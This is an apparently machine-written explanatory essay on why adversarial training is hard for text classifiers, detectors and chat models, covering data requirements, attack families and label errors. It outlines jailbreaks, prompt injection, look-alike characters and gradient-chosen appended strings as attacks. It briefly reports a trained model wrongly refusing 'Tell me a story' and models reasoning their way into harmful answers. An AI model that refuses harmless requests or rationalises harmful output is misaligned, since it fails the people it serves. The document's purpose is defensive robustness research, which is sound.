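# Why adversarial training struggles for text: labelled attack data, class imbalance and new attacks

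## What is adversarial training, and why is it harder with text?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Engineers attack the model's inputs, pair each attacked input with the correct output and train the model on the pairs, usually mixed with clean (unattacked) examples. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. It classified "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" correctly, but got it wrong when they changed "pleasing" to "satisfying". They also attacked a news classifier that had put a report on Soweto's hundredth birthday under world news. After they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, it put the report under science and technology with 95% confidence.

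An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or written to make a model give the wrong output. Research on such inputs goes back at least to attacks on spam filters in 2004, but most of the theory of how to train against them comes from work on images and fits text badly.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one optimisation nested inside another:

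$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs are drawn from. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss, $L$, is a score that rises as the model's output gets worse. Finally, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make.

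The inner $\max$ represents the attack, which finds the permitted alteration of a single input that causes the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the data to give the robust risk, the expected loss when the worst permitted alteration replaces each input. The outer $\min$ represents training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make the robust risk as low as possible.

Unlike patching known attacks, adversarial training comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack works, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the inner search finds the worst case.

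### Why the search works on pixels and not on words

For an image, $\mathcal{S}$ can be simple: every pixel may get lighter or darker by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The search moves every pixel a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\Pi$ brings the result back into the permitted set if it falls outside. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that a few runs get close to the worst case that a gradient-based attacker could find, although a much worse alteration could still exist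 where gradients don't lead.

Even so, the search takes a lot of computation, because each update of the model requires several attack steps first (*FreeLB*, 2019). A good search also doesn't guarantee a robust model. Under the strongest attacks tested, the image classifiers trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

The first difficulty with text is that a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) notes that $x+\delta$ makes no sense when $x$ is a sequence of symbols and $\delta$ is a small numerical change. For example, there is no word a hundredth of the way from "pleasing" to "satisfying".

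Gradients still exist, because the model turns symbols into numbers before it does anything else. They just don't point at valid words. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a way to get some use out of them. They represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is, and estimated the gain in loss $J$ from swapping character $a$ for character $b$ as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

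One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible swap this way. The ranking is an estimate because it uses the slope of the loss at the current text to predict the loss a whole character away, and the slope is reliable only for small changes.

Attacks that combine several word swaps are harder to search exhaustively because the combinations multiply. If $m$ words have $n$ substitutes each, there are $(n+1)^m$ versions, as Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) observe in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. For synonym swaps, Ivgi and Berant (2021) estimated in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* that short review sentences of about nine words had about 28 versions each, while full IMDB film reviews of about 242 words had $2.27 \times 10^{64}$. The estimate for full reviews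 appears to ignore their own rule that an attacker may swap only a tenth of the words. With the rule, an average review has something like $10^{37}$ versions, which is still too many to search. Every text attack therefore searches only some of the possible versions. This makes robust accuracy on text, the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack, an upper bound, because a better search might have found more errors.

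The set $\mathcal{S}$ is even harder to carry over to text. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a tiny change to every pixel. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" is about as small as a word edit gets, yet a model is right to change its answer. Counting the altered words does not help. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), explains that two edits of the same size can leave the meaning intact or reverse it.

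Researchers therefore build $\mathcal{S}$ out of rules of thumb. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) lists several common ones, such as swapping only tokens that the model represents similarly, keeping a word's first and last letters, leaving short words unchanged, and never altering the same word twice. Strict rules leave few attacks to train on. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required near-synonyms with the same part of speech and left function words unchanged, they found only 41 successful attacks that changed one or two words, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. Looser rules produce plenty of attacks, but some of the edited texts may no longer match their original labels.

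### Three ways of supplying the attacks

The form of adversarial training that takes the least computation augments the data once. Engineers train a model, attack it on each training example, give each attacked text the label of the original, and train a new model on the old and new texts together. They need to define which edits the attack may make, but the attack can be slow because it runs only once, before the final training. However, the attacked texts exploit the old model's mistakes, and the procedure doesn't include a search for the different mistakes the new model will make.

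Continual generation deals with that by attacking the current model throughout training. In the version that Ivgi and Berant tested, half of each batch is clean examples and half is fresh attacks. This is the closest that real text gets to the min-max formula, and it puts the whole combinatorial search inside the training loop. Some methods compromise. For example, A2T, from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), refreshes its attacks once per pass through the data.

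The other way out is to leave the words alone and perturb their embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this in four steps:

1. Look up the vector for each word and join the vectors into one long vector $s$.
2. Compute $g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\theta)$, the direction in which the probability of the correct label rises fastest.
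3. Move a distance $\varepsilon$ the opposite way: $r = -\varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$.
4. Train the model to give the label $y$ at $s + r$ as well as at $s$.

They also had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size. Otherwise the model could have learned vectors so large that a step of $\varepsilon$ would be negligible.

Small changes can be added to word vectors, as they can to pixels, so the low-compute gradient search used on images works here too. This method needs access to the model's internals, but no synonym list or check on meaning. However, it loses any connection to text that an attacker could type. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged that the perturbed vector corresponds to no word, so they proposed the method as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that mapping each perturbed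 vector back to the nearest token in the vocabulary returned the original token every time, which means the attacked input was identical to the clean example when converted back to text.

Ivgi and Berant compared all of these methods on the same data. The table shows robust accuracy against synonym swaps on IMDB reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It also gives training time as a multiple of ordinary training. The embedding method is *FreeLB*.

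| Source of attacks | IMDB: robust accuracy | IMDB: time | BoolQ: robust accuracy | BoolQ: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.2% | ×1 | 50.0% | ×1 |
| Eight random synonym variants per text, made once | 60.9% | ×8.0 | 61.3% | ×9.3 |
| Searched attacks, made once | 54.3% | ×60.0 | 62.3% | ×63.2 |
| Searched attacks, made continually | 78.9% | ×270.7 | 68.7% | ×215.9 |
| Embedding perturbation | 62.5% | ×1.8 | 55.8% | ×3.9 |

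Generating new attacks throughout training clearly works best on IMDB, but it takes about 270 times as long as ordinary training. On the nine-word review sentences it barely beat one-off attacks, 85.3% against 84.6%. This makes sense because, with 28 versions of a sentence, a new search has little left to find. More surprisingly, one-off attacks found by search did worse on IMDB than random synonym swaps that nobody had tested against any model, and they took more than seven times as long.

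Embedding perturbation has the most confusing results. In the table, it offers a good trade-off on IMDB and a mediocre one on BoolQ. But Altinisik and colleagues, who worked with BERT, a small language model from 2018, found that it gave no protection on IMDB. Averaged over four word-substitution attacks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the model fail) was 64% with ordinary training and 66% to 71% with embedding perturbation. Training with continual attacks on real words lowered it to between 49% and 60%. The lowest rate, 42%, came from adding back-translations (reviews machine-translated into another language and back), without any attack on the model. Fine-tuning took 79 minutes without a defence, about 160 with embedding perturbation, 211 with back-translation and 1,500 to 1,600 with continual attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier seen a similar order for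 character-swap attacks, which succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 87% after training on embedding noise and 69% after training on real swaps.

Newer work on larger models suggests the opposite. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, turned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 into an IMDB classifier and attacked it by appending strings of tokens chosen using gradients. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence and 58% after training on real token strings. It succeeded 8% of the time after training on perturbed embeddings, and 2% after training on perturbed activations deeper in the network. Training on real strings took about 3,750 trillion operations per step, while the two perturbation methods took 185 and 167 trillion. On two smaller models, training on perturbed embeddings only matched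 the defence from training on real strings, but it still took several times less computation.

These studies differ in the model, the amount of noise and the kind of attack, so we can't tell which difference explains the reversal. I read them as evidence that continuous adversarial training, the general name for perturbing embeddings or internal activations, can protect large models against appended strings, but as weaker evidence that it protects against reworded text.

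### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism. The families that edit an existing text differ mainly in the size of the unit they change, and *destroR* (2025) sorts them by that size. Character edits add, drop or swap letters. Word substitutions replace words with synonyms or words that fit the context. Paraphrase and back-translation rewrite whole sentences.

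Look-alike characters should be treated as a separate family of attacks because they change the text's encoding without visibly changing the text. A letter swapped in from another alphabet looks the same to a reader, but the model receives a different symbol. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a test of spam filters for text messages, confirmed that invisible alterations survive delivery over real phone networks.

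Other families of attack add text or write it from scratch. Appended strings, like those in the Llama experiment, often read as gibberish. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce output it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks use appended strings, while others use role-play to present the request as part of a fiction. Prompt injection redirects a model by hiding an instruction in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) adds content injection, which plants arbitrary or malicious text in a passage that a search system or an automated judge still rates as relevant.

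Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and watch the outputs.

### Three tasks and the labels they need

"Robust" means different things for different systems, and so does "labelled attack".

For a text $x$ with label $y$, a sentiment or topic classifier should predict $y$ for every edited version of $x$ in the permitted set. Training it to do this requires only ordinary labels, such as positive or negative for sentiment, and sport or business for topic. If the edits preserve a review's meaning, the attacked version has the same label as the original, so a team with 25,000 labelled reviews can generate as many labelled attacks as its computing time allows.

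A detector, such as a spam filter or a model that scans documents for hidden instructions, has "attack" as one of its classes. Its training data must contain real attacks that somebody has recognised and labelled, along with harmless texts labelled as harmless. Adversarial training adds disguised versions of the attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reserves a share $\alpha$ of the training data for documents rewritten to evade the detector, for instance by paraphrase. A disguised attack keeps the label "attack", much as an edited review keeps the label "positive". But disguised attacks have to be made from known ones, and rewording harmless mail will not produce an example of a fraud that nobody has yet reported.

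*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement for a chat model as output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. There is no label to preserve, so an attack need not keep the prompt's original meaning. This removes the problem of keeping edits faithful to an original, but also most of the limits on what an attacker may write.

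The training data changes accordingly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use a harmful prompt $x$, a safe answer $y$ and an unsafe answer $\hat{y}$, together with a separate set $\mathcal{D}_u$ of ordinary conversations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

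$f_\theta$ gives the probability that the model produces an answer. The attack $\delta$ is here a perturbation of the embeddings, chosen to make the unsafe answer as likely as possible. Training then pushes the model toward the safe answer and away from the unsafe one, and the last term keeps it useful on ordinary requests. An earlier team had found that a model trained without such a term could end up refusing everything.

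The safe answers are easy to write, since Xhonneux and colleagues used the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful prompt. It is harder to collect harmful requests that cover what people will really ask, and harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers found that an earlier model, trained on real token strings, refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

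## How many attack examples does robustness need?

The chat model that refused "Tell me a story" had learned a pattern in its training set that didn't hold outside it. Two averages make this kind of failure measurable. Hu and colleagues call them the empirical robust risk and the population robust risk:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

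Here $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ is the loss after the worst permitted alteration of an input. The empirical risk averages this loss over the $n$ training examples, and the population risk averages it over $q$, the distribution of examples the model could receive in use. Training directly lowers the empirical risk, but the population risk measures how well the defence works.

A classifier can be much more robust on its training examples than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained an image classifier on small colour photographs, the kind of data on which Mądry and colleagues had reached only 46% accuracy under attack. The classifier got almost every training photograph right even under attack. On new photographs, it got 87% right without an attack and 47% with one.

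A gap like this can have two causes: too few training examples, or examples from the wrong source. Let $R_{\text{src}}$ be the robust risk over an unlimited supply of examples from whatever source produced the training set. Then

$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}}=(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{src}})+(R_{\text{src}}-R_{\text{emp}})$$

Collecting more examples from the same source shrinks $R_{\text{src}}-R_{\text{emp}}$ but does not change $R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{src}}$. The best-known theory in this area covers only the number of examples.

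### A case where robustness provably takes more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied a deliberately simple problem. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers. A fixed list $\theta^*$, which the learner doesn't know, separates the classes. Its length is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. An input is the class pattern plus random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every entry:

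$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)$$

The attacker may change every entry by up to $\varepsilon$. The robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer.

The noise in this model grows with the dimension, as $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. Schmidt and colleagues chose that rate so that a single labelled example is enough to learn the ordinary task at every dimension. The learner sets its weights to $w = yx$ and classifies a new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Each entry is a very weak clue, but it adds about 1 to the score in the right direction, so all the entries together add about $d$. The noise in the weights multiplied by the noise in the new input adds a random amount of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}=c^2 d$. If $c$ is small, this is too little to change the sign of the score, however large $d$ is.

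An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights. Moving every entry by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. In ordinary use the wrong weights mostly cancel one another out. Under attack every one of them counts against the classifier, so the learner needs cleaner weights. Averaging $n$ examples cuts the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, whose average size is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the correct answer to survive, $\varepsilon$ times this amount has to stay below 1, the contribution of a typical entry. That gives

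$$n \;\gtrsim\; 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

A cleverer learner can't escape this growth. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, $c_1\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, while with fewer than $c_2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ every learning algorithm does about as badly as a coin flip. (The first half holds for moderate $\varepsilon$, up to a quarter. For very small $\varepsilon$ one example is still enough.)

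The proof of the lower limit uses the best estimate of $\theta^*$ available after $n$ examples, whose entries have typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, all of these entries can be smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can then subtract the entire estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one. After this change, no classifier learned from only those $n$ examples can tell the classes apart. The same change works against classifiers trained by different methods on the same data.

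Some numbers make the growth easier to see. Let every entry of $\theta^*$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $\sigma = 0.6\,d^{1/4}$, and let the attacker move each entry by $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Working out the error of the averaging rule directly gives:

| Dimensions $d$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Ordinary error from one example | Robust error from one example | Examples for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
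| 10,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 72% | about 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | about 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 60 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | about 170 |

The classifier in the middle row misclassifies three in a thousand clean inputs and almost all inputs under attack. It needs only 22 more examples to become robust. The number of examples required rises about sevenfold over the last hundredfold increase in dimension, approaching the tenfold increase that $\sqrt{d}$ implies.

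The theorem describes how fast the number of examples needed for robustness grows, and it shouldn't be used to estimate that number for a real dataset. In the bottom row, the paper's formula for the lower limit, $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, gives about 1.5 examples, far below the 170 that averaging needs. The result also depends on the noise growing with the dimension. If the noise in real data is much smaller, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge it might be, robustness needs fewer examples.

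Their experiments on real images support the same conclusion. The clearest evidence comes from a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, which is large enough to show where extra data stops helping. Ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### What carries over to text

In this theory, $n$ is the number of labelled original examples, and the learner can compute the attacks from them. For a sentiment classifier, the originals are ordinary labelled reviews, but for a detector or a chat model, they include attacks or harmful requests that someone first had to find.

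The attacker in the model also changes every number in the input slightly, which no text attacker can do. A word swap replaces one piece of the input completely and leaves most of it alone. The theory is closer to continuous adversarial training, where the perturbations are small changes to long lists of numbers, although we wouldn't expect the embeddings of real sentences to form two round clouds.

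Schmidt and colleagues' second model has discrete inputs, which sounds more like text. Each input is its class's pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s with some entries flipped at random. A classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries again needs many more examples to be robust. But if it first rounds each entry to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. A similar rounding step also reduced the data needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on colour photographs.

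The equivalent of rounding for text is to map each perturbed embedding back to the nearest token. This removes small numerical noise, but if an attacker types "satisfying" in place of "pleasing", the new word is already a valid token and rounding leaves it unchanged. Discrete tokens therefore don't make robustness easy for text. The second model does show that two problems can be equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense and still need very different amounts of data for robustness.

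*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) uses assumptions that fit word edits more closely. The attacker chooses from a list of $k$ possible corruptions of each input, which need not be close to the original by any numerical measure. The learner trains on clean data and takes all $k$ corruptions into account. A short list is realistic for synonym swaps in a nine-word review sentence, but not in a full film review. The results are upper bounds on how much worse performance can be on new data than on the training set. They can show that a certain amount of data is enough, but not that word attacks require more data than ordinary learning does.

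Prior information offers another way around the lower limit, probably the most important one for language models. The proof assumes that the learner has no useful information about $\theta^*$ beyond the examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more prior information could reduce the number of examples robustness requires. A language model already has a great deal of prior information from training on billions of words, so the number of attack examples it needs has to be found by experiment.

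### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a chat model, to refuse requests for 100 harmful behaviours, and varied the number and quality of the attack prompts used in training. For each behaviour, they used a text generator to produce 1,000 candidate prompts, working backwards from a harmful answer to a prompt that might produce it. They tested the candidates on the model and kept the ones that drew the most harmful responses. They also perturbed the embeddings of these prompts during training. The strongest test attack used the same kind of generator on a separate benchmark of 100 behaviours, and counted as successful on a behaviour if any of its many prompts worked.

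This attack succeeded 54% of the time with one distinct training prompt per behaviour and 22% with 16, an average drop of eight percentage points for each doubling of the data. The extra attack prompts didn't seem to make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It answered about 40% of those throughout.

Quality mattered at least as much. The researchers also trained a model on the 16 worst candidates per behaviour, prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from the undefended model. Robustness here means the share of behaviours for which the attack fails:

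| Training prompts per behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 16 poorly chosen | 39% |
| 1 well chosen | 46% |
| 16 well chosen | 78% |

On 100 test behaviours, 46% and 39% are only seven behaviours apart, too close to rank with confidence, so it is safer to say that one good prompt did about as well as 16 bad ones. The difference between 16 good prompts and 16 bad ones is far too large to be chance. The bad prompts still weren't useless, because the undefended model resisted the attack on only 2% of behaviours. Some of that improvement may come from the embedding perturbations, which were part of the training in every case.

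The exact percentages are uncertain, because in the paper's main comparison a model trained with 16 prompts per behaviour let the same attack through 32% of the time, not 22%. Differences of around ten points may therefore come from training settings or from how the researchers matched models for helpfulness. The bigger limitation is that similar generators wrote the training and test prompts. The experiment measures how quickly a model learns to resist attacks from one source as it trains on more of them, so it can't establish how many examples a model needs to resist attacks in general.

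Hu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why relevance should matter. Suppose the robust loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generator's prompts differ from the real distribution of prompts behind harmful answers by at most $\eta$ in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{src}}|\le 2M\eta$$

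The bound doesn't depend on $n$, so if a generator writes unrealistic prompts, more output from the same generator won't close the gap. In practice nobody can measure $\eta$, because nobody has the full distribution of harmful prompts. Keeping the 16 most effective candidates out of 1,000 also changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the models in the experiment. Attackers switch to whatever works, so their prompts don't come from a fixed distribution either.

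The role of diversity is harder to isolate, because going from one good prompt to 16 increases both the variety and the number of prompts. Comparing 16 varied prompts with 16 equally effective near-copies would separate the two effects, but Hu and colleagues didn't run that test. They did find that their generator's prompts resembled one another less than prompts from two standard attack methods did.

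Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that adversarial training usually steers a model toward fixed harmful answers, or relies on fixed pairs of harmful and harmless data, and so keeps producing the same few kinds of bad behaviour. Their method generates attacks without a target answer. It produced more varied harmful outputs, as measured by semantic entropy (roughly, how widely the outputs spread over different meanings), and the trained model resisted jailbreaks better. This supports the case for diversity, but the method's attacks may also be better in other ways.

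Adding more examples of the same kinds of attack may soon stop helping. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on two models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Training on 25% to 50% of the available successful jailbreaks was usually about as good as training on all of them, though results fluctuated somewhat against stronger attacks such as persuasion. This may be compatible with the steady gains from 1 to 16 prompts. If many jailbreaks in a collection use the same trick, half of the collection may already contain nearly every trick in it.

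### Larger models need fewer examples and more computation

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the need for attack data changes with the size of the model. They worked mainly with classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included spam detection and film reviews. Each classifier first trained on 20,000 clean examples. Adversarial training then went in rounds:

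1. Attack the current model by appending ten tokens chosen with gradients, and add 200 newly attacked texts to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean data, with at most 800 attacked ones, favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss.
3. Train on these 1,000 texts, then start again with a somewhat stronger attack.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Five rounds use only 1,000 attacked texts, compared with 20,000 clean ones. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

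Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds. The researchers trained the largest models for 5 rounds (1,000 attacked texts) and the smallest for 60 (12,000 attacked texts), so that each size used a similar amount of computation. With enough rounds, the attack success rate fell below 5% at every size.

Within each family, models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so large models don't seem to learn more from each attack. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead but didn't extend it, which suggests they need less data at least partly because they started ahead. Before any adversarial training, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But larger models don't always start out more robust. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to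 attack than one with 124 million.

Larger models need fewer attack examples, but training them still takes more computation. The computation needed per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest Pythia model needs about 1,500 times as much as the smallest. To break even, it would need about 1,500 times fewer examples, and the actual reduction is far smaller. When a program generates the attacks, as in this study, computation is the main constraint and smaller models are the better choice. Larger models could be the better choice for a detector whose attacks people have to find and label by hand, though Howe and colleagues didn't test that case.

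The number of examples needed also depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Attack success rose smoothly with the computation used for each attack, even against adversarially trained models. At every model size in the main comparison, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training computation by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

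### Robustness from a few dozen labels

Very few examples may be enough to restore a model's refusals when later training has weakened them. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), language models that had been taught to refuse harmful requests were then trained on harmless reasoning problems, and they began to produce reasoning that justified answering those requests. Adding 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data brought the attack success rate back down to a low level. Restoring a behaviour is probably much easier than creating it, and the result isn't evidence that 50 examples would protect a model against unfamiliar attacks.

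A more direct challenge comes from detectors of machine-written text. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained a detector called REACT on between 32 and 256 labelled texts, some by people and some by machines. A separate language model rewrote each text to sound more human. Its prompt included the most human-like and the most machine-like texts found so far, the first to imitate and the second to avoid. The detector learned from the originals and the rewrites together:

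$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l\mid X)\;-\;\alpha\,\log P(\text{machine}\mid \tilde{X})$$

Here $X$ is an original text with label $l$, $\tilde{X}$ is its rewrite, and $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps the rewrites from dominating. Another term pulls the detector's internal representations of a text and its rewrite together when they share a label and pushes them apart otherwise.

Across four datasets and four attacks, an average of 10% of the machine-written texts that REACT had recognised got past it after an attack. This table gives the attack success rate by the number of labelled texts:

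| Dataset | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts | 256 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| OUTFOX | 2.4% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| SemEval | 12.8% | 11.6% | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| RAID | 25.2% | 29.3% | 17.0% | 20.1% |

Eight times as many labels barely changed the average attack success rate, which fell from 10.3% to 9.7%. The extra labels did improve ordinary accuracy, from 79% to 92% on RAID. That improvement may hide some progress in robustness, because the attack success rate counts only texts that the detector classified correctly before the attack. A better detector gets more of the difficult texts right, and attacks may cause it to misclassify those more easily.

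"Few-shot" here refers only to the number of labelled texts. The detector trained on a fresh rewrite of every text in each of three passes, so it saw 96 rewrites with 32 labelled texts and 768 with 256. It was also built on RoBERTa, which had already been trained on a large body of text. Both facts help explain why the result doesn't contradict the theory, though they make it no less useful to someone with only 32 labels.

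The four attacks cover a narrow range. One masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps, one paraphrases, one translates the text into German and back, and one asks a large language model to imitate human writing. All four reword a text while trying to keep its meaning, much like the rewrites used in training. The tests included no misspellings, look-alike characters or appended strings, and none of the attacks searched for the rewrite most likely to fool this detector.

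The quality of the rewrites mattered more than the number of labels. When Duan and colleagues removed the human-like and machine-like examples from the rewriter's prompt, the average attack success rate rose from 10% to 24%. Training on these weaker rewrites was worse than no adversarial training on RAID with 256 labelled texts, where attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the detector trained on them, 29% against a detector with no adversarial training, and 20% against the full method.

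## Who labels the attacks, and are the labels right?

Even the weak rewrites from Duan and colleagues had correct labels, because a machine produced every one and "machine-written" was true whatever the text said. Most automatic attacks can't guarantee this. They rely on label inheritance, in which a program edits a sentence labelled "negative" and records the result as negative too, without anyone reading it. If the edited sentence is no longer negative, the model is trained on a wrong label.

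### An edit that changes the right answer

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language. One attack altered a film review that praises several moments but says the writer was "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". The classifier had labelled the review negative with 89.2% confidence. The BAE attack, which replaces words with others that a language model predicts would fit, changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and the classifier switched to positive with 84.4% confidence. This counts as a successful attack because the output changed, but the new label is correct because the edited review is positive.

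Suppose an engineer now trains the model on the edited review with its inherited label, "negative". The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With two classes, an example pushes the model's score with a strength of $1-p$. That is $1-0.892=0.108$ for the original review and $1-0.156=0.844$ for the edited one, so the mislabelled example pushes almost eight times as hard. The model can lower this loss by treating "satisfied" as a sign of a negative review, or by giving less weight to the reviewer's verdict and more to the complaints before it. Either change makes it worse at classifying reviews. A single example won't do much harm among thousands, but if an attack program keeps making the same kind of swap, the model can learn the pattern.

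Other attacks on the same review kept the label intact. One replaced "dissatisfied" with "displeased", and another only misspelled "nevertheless". The trouble is that the attack program can't tell these cases apart, and its search favours the bad ones. It keeps edits that change the model's output, and reversing the meaning is a good way to do that. Let $q$ be the share of candidate edits that change the true label, $a$ the chance that the model notices such a change, and $e$ the chance that a harmless edit fools it. The share of successful attacks with a wrong inherited label is then

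$$w=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)e}$$

Label errors can become more common among successful attacks as adversarial training makes a model more robust. In an invented example, 10% of edits change the correct label, the model correctly changes its prediction for 90% of those, and 20% of harmless edits fool it. A third of the successful attacks then have wrong labels. If training cuts the share of harmless edits that fool the model to 2% and the other figures stay the same, the share of wrong labels rises to 83%.

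### What human readers found

Researchers checked early attacks with human readers, and the results looked good. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to choose synonym swaps. People still classified the edited texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, came to a different conclusion about this attack and a later one, TextFooler. They suspected that people call two sentences "similar" whenever only a few words differ, so they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both well below 4 ("agree"). In a description of a film, for example, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and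 "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

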